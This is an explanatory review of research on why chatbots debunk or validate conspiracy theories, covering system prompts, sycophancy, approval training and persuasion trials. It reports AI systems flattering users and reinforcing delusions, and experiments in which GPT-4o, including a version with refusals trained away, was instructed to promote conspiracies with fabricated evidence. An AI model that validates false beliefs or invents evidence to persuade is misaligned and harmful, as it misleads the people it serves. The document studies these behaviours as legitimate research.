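# How task instructions make one chatbot a debunker and another a validator

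## How a chatbot gets its goal, and how to compare two that differ

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write replies. Psychologists have used these models to argue with people about conspiracy theories, and the conversations change beliefs more than most earlier corrections did. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) instructed two OpenAI models to argue against a theory that each participant had named and believed. Average belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale with GPT-4 and by 14.6 with GPT-5.2. It fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic.

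Ordinary assistants built on similar models do not reliably debunk conspiracy theories. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held long conversations with ChatGPT without instructing it to debunk, and found that it encouraged conspiratorial thinking. GPT-4o powered the worse of the two ChatGPT versions they tested. Yet when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, told GPT-4o to argue against a theory, belief fell by 12.9 points among people who had been unsure about it.

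David Rand, who co-wrote both belief-change papers, told The Wall Street Journal that commercial chatbots mostly give good information, but that the AI also has "a goal to validate". Users don't type in that goal. To find its source, readers need to know what shapes a reply and what the studies measure.

A conspiracy theory, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand define it, explains an important event as a secret, malevolent plot by powerful actors. Such a theory can be true. The Nixon White House conspired to cover up its part in the Watergate affair, and both research teams acknowledge that some conspiracies are real. A chatbot that rejected every conspiracy theory would therefore sometimes be wrong, and agreeing with a believer is not an error in itself. Most of the theories people bring to these trials, such as a faked moon landing, have much less evidence behind them.

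In the trials, a participant describes a theory in a few sentences, and a language model condenses the description into one statement (the focal belief). The participant rates that statement on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true), then rates it again after the conversation. Belief change is the second rating minus the first, so −12 means that belief fell by 12 points. After a fall of that size, a believer usually still believes the theory. With GPT-5.2, for example, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which is still on the "true" side of the scale.

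Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm the user regardless of whether the user is right. Researchers roughly agree on this idea but much less on how to measure it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists measures that range from agreement with false claims to a failure to question how someone frames a request for advice. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction or resistance. By that standard, a chatbot that confirms the Watergate cover-up is not being sycophantic, because the cover-up did happen. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, add that a reply can adopt a user's perspective without endorsing a claim. This matters for conspiracy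 theories because a chatbot that helps a believer look for the people behind a plot has accepted that there was one, even if it never says so.

### The layers behind a reply

A chatbot starts as a model trained on text that contains both conspiracy theories and rebuttals of them, so it can continue in either direction. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model then writes responses to prompts, and the company scores them with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules, and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior, and OpenAI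 calls the choice of signals a difficult question.

The next layer is the system prompt, the text that an operator places before the conversation to give the model its role, goal and limits. It is quick to change because the model doesn't have to be retrained. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Late on the Sunday after the release, staff edited the system prompt to soften this behavior, which OpenAI said mitigated much of the harm. On Monday they began to treat the same fault in the model itself by restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

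OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that users interact with a system that includes memory, custom instructions and monitoring as well as the model. In consumer apps, memory adds facts about the user from earlier conversations to the text the model reads. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people and gave models profiles drawn from those chats. Agreement sycophancy in personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

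Some layers of a chatbot can't be seen from outside. Kirgis and colleagues list safety filters, tool access and the numerical compression of a model's weights among the things that can differ under one model name. OpenAI has also said it might switch models partway through a sensitive conversation, but nothing indicates that this happens when researchers reach GPT-4o through the API, the programming interface that bypasses the consumer app.

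The user's own words come last. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which models deferred more often to beliefs stated in the first person than in the third. A committed believer who opens with "I know that..." will therefore probably get more agreement than a curious user who asks about the same theory. Users can also give explicit instructions. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, treats itself, the operator and the user as separate parties whose wishes the model must weigh, and OpenAI ranks instructions in a similar way.

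### Four candidate causes

Any of these layers could make one chatbot a debunker and another a validator. Four explanations recur, and each has its own test.

1. The written instruction is text that the model reads during the conversation and that tells it how to treat the belief. A researcher tests it by changing the text and leaving the model, the users and the length of the conversation alone.

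2. The conversational goal is the outcome at which the replies aim, such as changing a belief, informing the user or pleasing the user. It need not be written anywhere, so researchers often have to infer it from the replies.

3. Approval training is the part of preference training that rewards replies for pleasing the user. (Preference training raises the probability of replies that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate more highly.) A clean test needs two models that differ only in what their training rewarded.

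4. Capability is what the model can do when properly asked: the facts it can recall and the arguments it can build. If a model debunks a theory well on request, a lack of ability cannot be why it goes along with the same theory at other times.

Instruction, training and capability influence a chatbot's replies from outside the conversation. The goal lies between these influences and the replies, because instructions and training change replies largely by changing the chatbot's goal. Crediting an instruction with ten points of belief change and then crediting the goal with the same ten points therefore counts them twice.

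*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An unmodified GPT chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one explicitly instructed to supply evidence confirming the user's guess, so nobody could have told from the replies alone which one had the instruction. When people instead saw random examples that fitted the true rule, 29.5% of them discovered it, nearly five times the rate with the unmodified chatbot. The task had nothing to do with conspiracy theories, so the experiment does not establish that default assistants act like instructed validators when discussing them.

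The line between instruction and training is also blurred. Anthropic wrote a document of values for Claude and used it in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at more than 35,000 tokens (word fragments), over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. It reads like an instruction, but it was not in the system prompt when Willison's example surfaced. In a smaller case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for "social harmony" without mentioning sycophancy, and the criteria rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on grades from these criteria, which its users would never have seen, agreed inappropriately more often than one trained on the opposite criteria.

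Training can also give a model a goal that contradicts the developer's written rules. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The company thinks a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, probably helped make the model more sycophantic.

Text that the model reads during the conversation counts as an instruction, while the effect of text that has already changed the model's weights counts as training, even if that text is written as a set of orders. This rule sorts most cases but works less well for memory, which enters the conversation as text and may contain no instructions. A profile that mentions someone's distrust of vaccines is context, and what the model does with it depends on training.

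### Dividing a gap between two causes

Suppose two chatbots built on equally capable models differ in both their instructions and their training, and have opposite effects on belief. How much of that difference comes from each? Each cell in this table gives an invented figure for the average change in belief after a conversation.

| | No instruction | Told to debunk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approval-trained model | +4 | −12 |
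| Accuracy-trained model | −5 | −13 |

The validator, the approval-trained model with no instruction, raises belief by 4 points. The debunker, the accuracy-trained model with a debunking instruction, lowers it by 13 points, which makes the gap between them 17 points.

One way to get from the first chatbot to the second is to add the instruction and then swap the training. Adding the instruction moves belief change from +4 to −12, and swapping the training moves it from −12 to −13. In this order, the instruction accounts for 16 of the 17 points of difference.

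If we swap the training before adding the instruction, the swap moves the result from +4 to −5, a change of 9 points, and the instruction moves it from −5 to −13, a change of 8. Training is now the larger cause, although no number in the table has changed.

The routes give different results because the two causes overlap. If their effects simply added up, a model with both changes would lower belief by 21 points (4 − 16 − 9 = −21). In the table it lowers belief by only 13. The other 8 points are correction that either change would have supplied alone, because telling a model to challenge false claims has less effect when it already does so.

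A common compromise is to average over the possible orders, a method that game theorists call the Shapley value. The instruction gets (16 + 8) / 2 = 12 points and training gets (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, for a total of 17. This method splits the 8 points of overlap equally. The equal split treats both causes alike, but it is a convention, and no measurement could show that 12 is the instruction's "true" share.

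When causes interact like this, the useful figure depends on the decision. For an operator deciding whether to add a debunking instruction, it is 16 if the model is approval-trained and 8 if it is accuracy-trained. For a developer whose users mostly chat without any instruction about conspiracy theories, it is the 9 points that better training would bring, and the 12 is not useful to the developer or to either operator.

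Adding capability as a third cause, alongside instruction and training, makes the comparison more complicated. With two settings for each cause, there are eight combinations to test and six possible orders in which to change the causes one at a time. The conversational goal cannot simply be added as a fourth cause, because changing the instruction or the training usually changes the goal too.

### What blocks a direct subtraction

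With real data, subtracting the behavior of an ordinary assistant in one study from the effect of a debunking chatbot in another wouldn't be a fair comparison, because the main studies differ in too many ways at once.

| Study | Who talked to the chatbot | Access | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Believers, starting at 50 or above | API | Three AI messages | Belief rating, 0–100 |
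| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | Undecided people, starting between 25 and 75 | API | Up to 10 participant messages | Belief rating, 0–100 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A language model playing a user | App and API | 20 turns | Graded transcripts |

The starting point limits how far a rating can move. Believers in the first trial began at about 81 on average, so a chatbot could have raised their average belief by about 19 points at most, while an undecided person at 50 can move 50 points in either direction. Equal changes in points may also not be equivalent, because a 12-point fall removes about 22% of a rating of 55 but only 15% of a rating of 80.

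The simulated user in the third study has no belief to measure. Kirgis and colleagues had Kimi K2, an openly available language model, play a trusting "seeker" who would follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but not lead it there. Research assistants then marked each of ChatGPT's replies for eight behaviors, including pushback, sycophancy and delusion reinforcement, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. ChatGPT-4o scored 3.57 per turn for delusion reinforcement in the app. That score can't be converted into points on a belief slider, because a highly sycophantic reply might not change a person's belief, while one that the graders barely marked might. The grading is also noisy, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two human graders across all behaviors.

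The length of the conversation matters in a comparison because a chatbot's behavior drifts over many turns. In the app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 showed similar levels of delusion reinforcement and escalation for the first few turns but differed sharply in the second half of the conversation. A comparison that stopped after three replies would have missed most of the difference.

No fixed correction can account for the gap between app and API results. On the combined score for the four harmful behaviors, ChatGPT-4o scored much higher through the API (12.70 per turn) than in the app (7.40), while ChatGPT-5 scored slightly lower through the API (1.95) than in the app (2.26). Results also changed over time. Through the API, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior in August 2025, but by October helpful behavior was more common. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary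 chats, so they could not test how a chatbot's memory affects a believer who returns every day.

The two belief-change trials are more similar to each other. In both, every participant who discussed a conspiracy theory did so with a model that had instructions about how to treat the theory, so neither trial measured the effect of discussing it with a default assistant that had no such instructions.

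## The instruction that makes a chatbot a debunker

A system prompt of about 120 words turned GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, into a debunker. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) includes the full prompt, along with the prompts for the control groups. The debunking prompt gives the model a goal and some information about the user. It contains no facts about any conspiracy theory and names no persuasive techniques, so GPT-4 Turbo came up with the arguments itself.

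### The prompt, piece by piece

The prompt's first sentence instructs GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade" users to stop believing a stated theory. In an ordinary chat, which has no such instruction, a default assistant has to guess from the user's message whether the person wants a correction, a summary, sympathy or help with a blog post. The prompt also calls the belief an unsupported conspiracy theory, so GPT-4 Turbo did not have to work out whether the participant was right before it started to argue.

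The instruction then gives the theory, using the one-sentence summary that the participant had rated. The researchers had told GPT-4 Turbo to write the summary as a plain assertion, without evidence or judgment, so that a believer would accept the wording. They excluded people who said it misstated their belief. In an ordinary chat, nobody writes such a summary. A user can move from doubts about one official report to a worldwide cover-up over twenty messages without ever giving the assistant a fixed claim to disagree with.

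The instruction then gives the participant's belief rating and explains the 0–100 scale. A default assistant can only infer from tone how convinced someone is. Every debunking conversation in the trial included the rating, so the results can't show whether it helped.

The participant's own reasons are probably a more important addition. Before the conversation, the researchers asked people in a survey what evidence or events had led them to the theory, and gave the model each answer as the user's first message. In the prompt, they told the model to persuade the user "based on their own reasoning". GPT-4 Turbo could therefore directly address the evidence that mattered to that person. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, Rand gave the example of believers who say that the World Trade Center must have been demolished because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. The useful reply is that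 steel loses about half its strength well before it melts. A general defense of the official account of 9/11 might not mention this.

In such an opening, the user also states a belief firmly and in the first person, which tends to make a default assistant agree. In the trial, the system prompt steered the chatbot away from agreement.

The last two sentences of the prompt are requests for a conversation in which people can "reflect on, and change, their beliefs", and for simple language. All the control prompts also include the request for simple language, so it cannot explain any difference between the groups.

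The prompt includes no instruction to be accurate and no exception for theories that are true. GPT-4 Turbo had no web search in the trial and no hidden reasoning steps, so its facts came from its training. The researchers set no limit on the length of its replies, which often ran to hundreds of words.

The public version of the chatbot, at debunkbot.com, uses a slightly different prompt, which Dollman (2025) quotes in *Debunkbot Analysis*. It replaces "conspiracy theory" with "epistemically fraught belief" (roughly, a belief on shaky grounds). The site first uses ChatGPT to check whether a visitor has described a conspiracy theory. In 44% of the cases Dollman counted, the visitor had not, according to ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of those visitors continued anyway. The chatbot was then instructed to argue against whatever they had typed. In Dollman's test conversation, it argued against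 the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, although whether it did is an open question.

### What the trial found

The trial had two main studies of American adults from an online survey panel. The researchers assigned about 60% of the believers to discuss their theory with the debunking chatbot and the rest to discuss something else with a chatbot. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations lasted three rounds and 8.4 minutes on average. The published paper reports 2,190 believers.

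In Study 1, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In Study 2, the difference was 12.3 points. Relative to its starting level, belief fell by 21% and 19% in the two debunking groups and by 1% and 3% in the control groups. After the conversation, 27.4% of the debunking group in Study 1 rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

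Costello and colleagues contacted the Study 1 participants again and found no significant return toward the original belief both ten days and two months later. About a third of the participants had dropped out by the two-month survey, at nearly the same rate in both groups. When the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had fully returned to their starting belief, they still estimated an effect of 12.7 points.

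The paper has since gone through a correction. In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems with a paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 believers. The description of these files still reports an average reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The values of 16.8 and 12.3 come from the original analysis and may shift a little.

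Political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The evidence that a chatbot with this kind of instruction lowers belief therefore doesn't rest on the 2024 dataset alone.

The chatbot's arguments were also mostly accurate, at least in the sample the researchers checked. A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims from example conversations on 11 kinds of conspiracy theory, and judged 127 true and one misleading. That is reassuring given that the prompt never mentions accuracy, but the sample was small compared with the total number of conversations.

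Only 1.2% of participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a CIA program of mind-control experiments. The prompt directed GPT-4 Turbo to argue against these as well. Belief did not fall significantly in this group. It rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but the confidence interval runs from −39 to +52, so this estimate alone is very weak evidence. However, the effect for true conspiracies differed significantly from the effect for the rest, and belief in the theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated least plausible fell by 16.3 points.

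This pattern suggests that the instruction's effect depends on the available evidence. A model told to debunk MK Ultra has little evidence to use. It might also concede that the theory is true, or the participant might know enough to reject its arguments, and the averages can't separate these possibilities. Costello and colleagues left open how far AI persuasion favors true claims over false ones. Testing that properly requires instructing the same kind of model to promote a false theory.

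### What the control group leaves out

The researchers split the control group into three. Some people talked about their experiences with the American medical system, some talked about firefighters, and the rest debated whether cats or dogs are better. The pet debate was a good choice because its prompt called for disagreement. If arguing with a chatbot made people less sure of their beliefs in general, belief in conspiracy theories should have fallen in this group too. The three groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them.

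All three control prompts told the model to avoid conspiracy theories, so the 16.8 points are the difference between discussing a theory with a model told to debunk it and not discussing it at all. Like the later belief-change trials, this one had no group that discussed a theory with an uninstructed model. That is its most important limitation for comparing debunkers with validators.

Because no group talked to GPT-4 Turbo without the instruction, we can't tell from the trial how much the instruction contributed to the 16.8-point drop in belief in Study 1. If the uninstructed model would have lowered belief by 5 points, for example, the instruction would account for about 12 points. If the uninstructed model would have raised belief by 4 points, the instruction would account for about 21.

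A dropped measure in Study 2 hints at how the model behaved under a different request. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to write petitions opposing each participant's theory, planning to see who would sign, but many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. For someone who believed that the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition calling for more government transparency about aliens. Crowd workers later rated 404 of the petitions at least twice, and a majority of raters judged only 199 of them to be against the theory.

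GPT-4 Turbo wrote strong rebuttals to believers, but a different request led it to write a petition that a believer could have signed. This makes it harder to assume that the model reliably opposes any conspiracy theory it is given. It doesn't replace the missing control group, though, because writing a petition is a different task from holding a conversation.

### Facts, persuasion and tone

The debunking prompt combines several elements, which the 2024 trial tested only together. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues separated them by assigning 1,297 people to eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4, roughly 160 people per version.

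Most of the changes made little difference. The chatbot still lowered belief when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on hiding the goal. It also lowered belief when the researchers asked people to debate it, when it kept its messages concise, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade.

The only version with no detectable effect on belief was the one in which the researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. With about 160 people, they could have missed a small effect, but the contrast with the facts-only version is still striking, because that version worked without any further persuasion.

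The words "very effectively persuade" therefore seem to matter less than they first appear to. They may mainly get the model to present counterevidence it would otherwise leave out. A default assistant built on the same model was trained on the same facts, but a user who asks for help investigating a plot hasn't asked for them. If so, an instruction to present the relevant facts would have much of the same effect as an instruction to debunk. But the facts-only version was still a researcher's instruction, so it doesn't show how a default assistant would behave either.

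Rapport seems to contribute less than facts. In the 2024 trial, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the tactics in each conversation. It rated the use of evidence-based alternative explanations as extensive in 83% of conversations, and the use of sympathy and common ground as only moderate in most of them. The researchers did not check these ratings against trained human raters. *Just the Facts* also tested which tactics statistically accounted for the change in belief, and only reasoning-based tactics were significant. This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because nobody randomly assigned the tactics within a conversation. GPT-4 may have used more evidence with people who were already open to it.

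Researchers tested whether facts alone explain a debunking chatbot's effect by comparing it with a written fact sheet. They did this shortly after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026), the two experiments included 1,514 people with conspiratorial beliefs about one of the events. Some talked to the chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini models in these experiments, while others read a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information or chatted about cats and dogs.

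*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports the Trump experiment, which had 789 participants. Belief was 0.38 standard deviations lower in the group that had the debunking conversation than in the groups that read the fact sheet or discussed something irrelevant. Unlike the fact sheet, the chatbot could choose facts to fit what each person had said, so the result supports the idea that the user's own reasons are an important part of the prompt.

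The effect was smaller than in the 2024 trial, where the differences were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations. One likely reason is that few facts are available in the days after a shooting. Rand told New Atlas that for the classic theories "there's a lot of debunking information around". But the model, the instructions and the comparison group also differed. The Gemini chatbot had instructions to ask questions, admit when there was too little evidence for a conclusion and point people to credible sources, none of which is in the 2024 prompt.

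Alternatively, people may be persuaded because the facts come from a machine, which they may see as neutral or unusually knowledgeable. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They had 955 people talk to an AI that used facts and evidence to argue against one of their beliefs. The researchers presented it to some people as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a human-like conversational tone. People's confidence in their beliefs fell in all conditions, with no significant differences between them. It also fell among participants who discussed dubious beliefs that involved no conspiracy.

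The messenger sometimes matters. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed on health topics even though people know they are talking to an AI. Suspected bias can also make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots corrected misconceptions. The stronger of its two treatments lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and made them less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Neither finding suggests that people believe debunking chatbots simply because they are machines.

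Tone is the part of a reply that looks most like sycophancy, so it should be considered separately from content. Rand told The Wall Street Journal about unpublished experiments in which researchers made the debunking chatbot affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. The condescending version was somewhat less effective, but only when people knew they were talking to an AI. When they thought they were talking to an expert, condescension made them less interested in talking but did not reduce the effect.

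A debunker can be as warm as a validator. Dollman found the DebunkBot's manner a little too friendly. One of its messages began by praising the visitor's "important points about trust in large organizations", and another by appreciating the visitor's candor. A reader who saw only these first lines could easily take the chatbot for a sycophantic assistant, but in the paragraphs that followed, it argued against the theory.

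Dollman also thought the chatbot was too reactive. It answered each point as it came up and was evasive when pressed for details. Three-quarters of the way through, Dollman asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the laboratory theory and got the most convincing answer of the conversation. One conversation is limited evidence, but it points to a possible weakness in a prompt built so closely around the user's own reasons, since the strongest counterevidence may concern something the user never brought up.

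### A chatbot that only asks questions

A chatbot can also have a milder goal than persuasion. "Street epistemology" means talking to people about how they came to hold a belief and how reliable their reasons are, without arguing against it. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, built a chatbot to do this. It first asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, then discussed their reservations about it. It introduced no facts or statistics of its own.

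The study began with 2,036 American adults. Most of them rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and for each person the researchers picked one theory that person had rated 6 or higher, preferably close to 8. Some people then talked to the chatbot, while others, working alone, wrote down either their reservations about the theory or their reasons for believing it.

Belief fell significantly in all three groups, with no significant differences between them, so the chatbot did no better than an empty text box. This fits the finding from *Just the Facts* that a debunking chatbot loses its effect when it can't use counterevidence. At first sight, though, the two studies seem to disagree about whether a conversation without facts can lower belief at all.

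Part of the answer may be that Meyer and colleagues had no group that simply rated the same theory twice. They also selected theories that people had rated highly, and such ratings tend to drift down a little when people are asked again, because some were high by chance. In the 2024 trial, the control groups' ratings dropped by 1% and 3% without any discussion of their theories. Some of the decline in the street epistemology study could be this kind of drift, and we can't tell how much by comparing its groups. It is also possible that asking people for their own doubts works where pressing them to change their minds without evidence does not.

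Reflection also weakened ordinary beliefs. When another group wrote about their reservations about everyday food claims, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism, their belief fell about as much. If reflection weakens ordinary and conspiracy beliefs alike, it doesn't particularly help people tell true claims from false ones. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the method could weaken true beliefs, at least for a while. The fact-based debunker seems to do better here, since belief in real conspiracies did not fall significantly in the 2024 trial, although few people discussed one.

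The milder goal has an ethical advantage, because the chatbot never has to judge whether the theory is true and can't mislead anyone with an invented fact. But none of the exercises had a significant effect on the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, who are the people researchers worry about most. In the 2024 trial, by contrast, belief fell by about 9 points even among the most conspiracy-minded tenth.

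### Whether the need outlasts the belief

Many psychologists doubt that facts address the underlying causes of conspiracy beliefs. Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and Aleksandra Cichocka explain these beliefs partly by psychological needs, such as the wish for control over one's surroundings. Other researchers emphasize certainty, security or the wish to feel unique. If a theory meets such a need, a chatbot could talk someone out of the theory without addressing the need. The person might then go back to the old theory or find a new one.

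The 2024 paper by Costello and colleagues mainly challenges the view that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet psychological needs, and several of its results count against that view. If people still needed the theory, they should have drifted back to it, but their belief was no higher after two months than right after the conversation. People also didn't seem to swap one theory for another. In Study 1, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. For those they had believed at the start but did not discuss, average belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group, and a gap of about 5 points remained two months later. The chatbot lowered belief mostly with evidence and seldom addressed psychological needs.

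These are good replies to the strong claim that evidence can't persuade believers, but they are less decisive against the claim that needs matter too. The trial did not measure whether people felt more in control or more secure after the conversation, so we don't know what happened to those needs. The more important people said a theory was to their worldview, the less the chatbot moved them, and at the highest level of importance the estimated effect was only 5.8 points. This gives some support to the needs account, since a needs theorist would expect something like it. Costello and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a role for needs and motivations. Needs probably make some beliefs harder to change, but not impossible.

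In a small study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, Conway (2025) had 15 people discuss alleged fraud in the 2020 US presidential election with a ChatGPT-based chatbot for three rounds, while 10 others discussed the best genre of music. The median change was zero on every measure in both groups. Conway argues that short factual rebuttals rarely change beliefs that come from mistrust of institutions or support a partisan identity. He recommends longer, repeated conversations that address those causes directly.

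The thesis is weak evidence against the larger trial. Fifteen people are too few to detect an average drop as large as the one Costello and colleagues found, and Conway reports that the chatbot drifted from its prompt and made unsupported claims, so participants did not all get the same treatment. The 2024 trial also included believers in election fraud, and their belief fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group. Still, a median of zero means that at least half of Conway's participants did not lower their rating, and a large trial can find an average drop even if many of its participants did not lower theirs.

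The public DebunkBot site shows that spread more clearly. Among the visitors whose data Dollman analyzed, 61% were less certain of their theory after the conversation, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pattern was to start and end with a certainty of 100. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many people became more certain because of the chatbot. Dollman suspects that some visitors were trolling, and the site's invitation to test your beliefs against an AI may have encouraged people to see keeping their belief as winning.

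Those visitors were also an unusual group of believers. About 68% leaned Democratic, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. The 2024 participants were paid to take surveys. Costello and colleagues think it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers will choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. If they open an ordinary assistant instead, it will have no instruction to debunk their beliefs.

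## What happens when the same model is told to argue the other way

Keeping the model the same and reversing its instruction is the cleanest way to measure what the instruction does. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with GPT-4o on 2,724 American adults. The researchers told GPT-4o to argue against a conspiracy theory in about half of the conversations, and to argue that the theory was true, which they call "bunking", in the rest. Since the paper first appeared in January 2026, they have added a fourth experiment with newer models from four companies.

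Everyone who took part was undecided. Each person named a theory and explained why they partly believed it and partly doubted it. A language model checked that the uncertainty was genuine, and the researchers kept only people who then rated the theory between 25 and 75. Because participants were undecided, they could be randomly assigned to either chatbot. If the promoting chatbot had talked only to skeptics and the debunking chatbot only to believers, a difference in results might have come from the many other ways in which those groups differ.

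The two prompts were identical except for the side GPT-4o had to take. Both told it to build the most compelling case it could, to argue as a confident expert and to persist if the participant pushed it off topic. In the first two experiments, both also allowed it to invent evidence. As in the 2024 trial, the opening message was in the participant's own words. Participants could send up to ten messages but sent four or five on average, and the typical conversation lasted less than six minutes.

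### Opposite effects of about the same size

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a research organization, had trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The second and third used standard GPT-4o, but in the third the researchers told it to argue only with accurate information. The table gives the average change in belief, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Model and prompt | Participants | Told to promote | Told to debunk |
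|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safeguards trained away, invention permitted | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, invention permitted | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, reversing the instruction moved average belief by about 25 points. Promoting and debunking did not differ significantly in strength, and participants rated the promoting chatbot as more informative and collaborative.

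Training away the safeguards made no significant difference either, because the standard model already tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to. Both models received the same prompts, but FAR.AI's training had changed only the model's willingness to refuse, so we can infer little from the comparison about training that rewards user approval.

An AI fact-checker with web access classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot that promoted one was nearly always misleading the participant. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft ("chemtrails") to control people's behavior, and rated the idea 49. Standard GPT-4o supported the theory with fabricated evidence, and the rating rose to 99.

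Very large shifts were more common with debunking than with promotion. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points toward the chatbot's side, compared with 7% in the promoting group. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs more fully. Some of the difference may come from the scale. People started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. The researchers made this comparison only after they had seen the data, although they found the same pattern in the fourth experiment.

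### Correcting the promoted belief

To keep people from leaving with a belief the chatbot had given them, the researchers told everyone in the promoting group that the AI might have used false information and had them confirm that they understood. Each person then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and an instruction to rebut each false claim in it.

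In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during this correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. The person who had come to believe in chemtrails finished with a rating of 10. So the same model could raise a person's belief and then lower it in one sitting because the researchers had changed its instruction.

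Conditions favored the correction, which came within minutes, when people had just read that the first chatbot had probably misled them. Someone who talks to a promoting chatbot at home gets no such notice. The researchers took the last rating right after the correction, so we don't know how long the promoted belief would have lasted without it, or whether any of that belief later came back.

The correction also left belief higher than debunking alone did. People in the first experiment who heard only the debunking chatbot ended about 12 points below their starting level, twice as far below as people who heard the case for the theory and then the correction. The promoting conversation may have had some lasting effect, or the difference may have arisen because the correction was meant to rebut particular false claims, not the theory as a whole.

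### What the accuracy clause changed

In the third experiment, the researchers removed GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to be persuasive while always using accurate and truthful arguments. The promoting effect dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6. The debunking effect went from 12.9 to 11.0, a change small enough to be due to chance.

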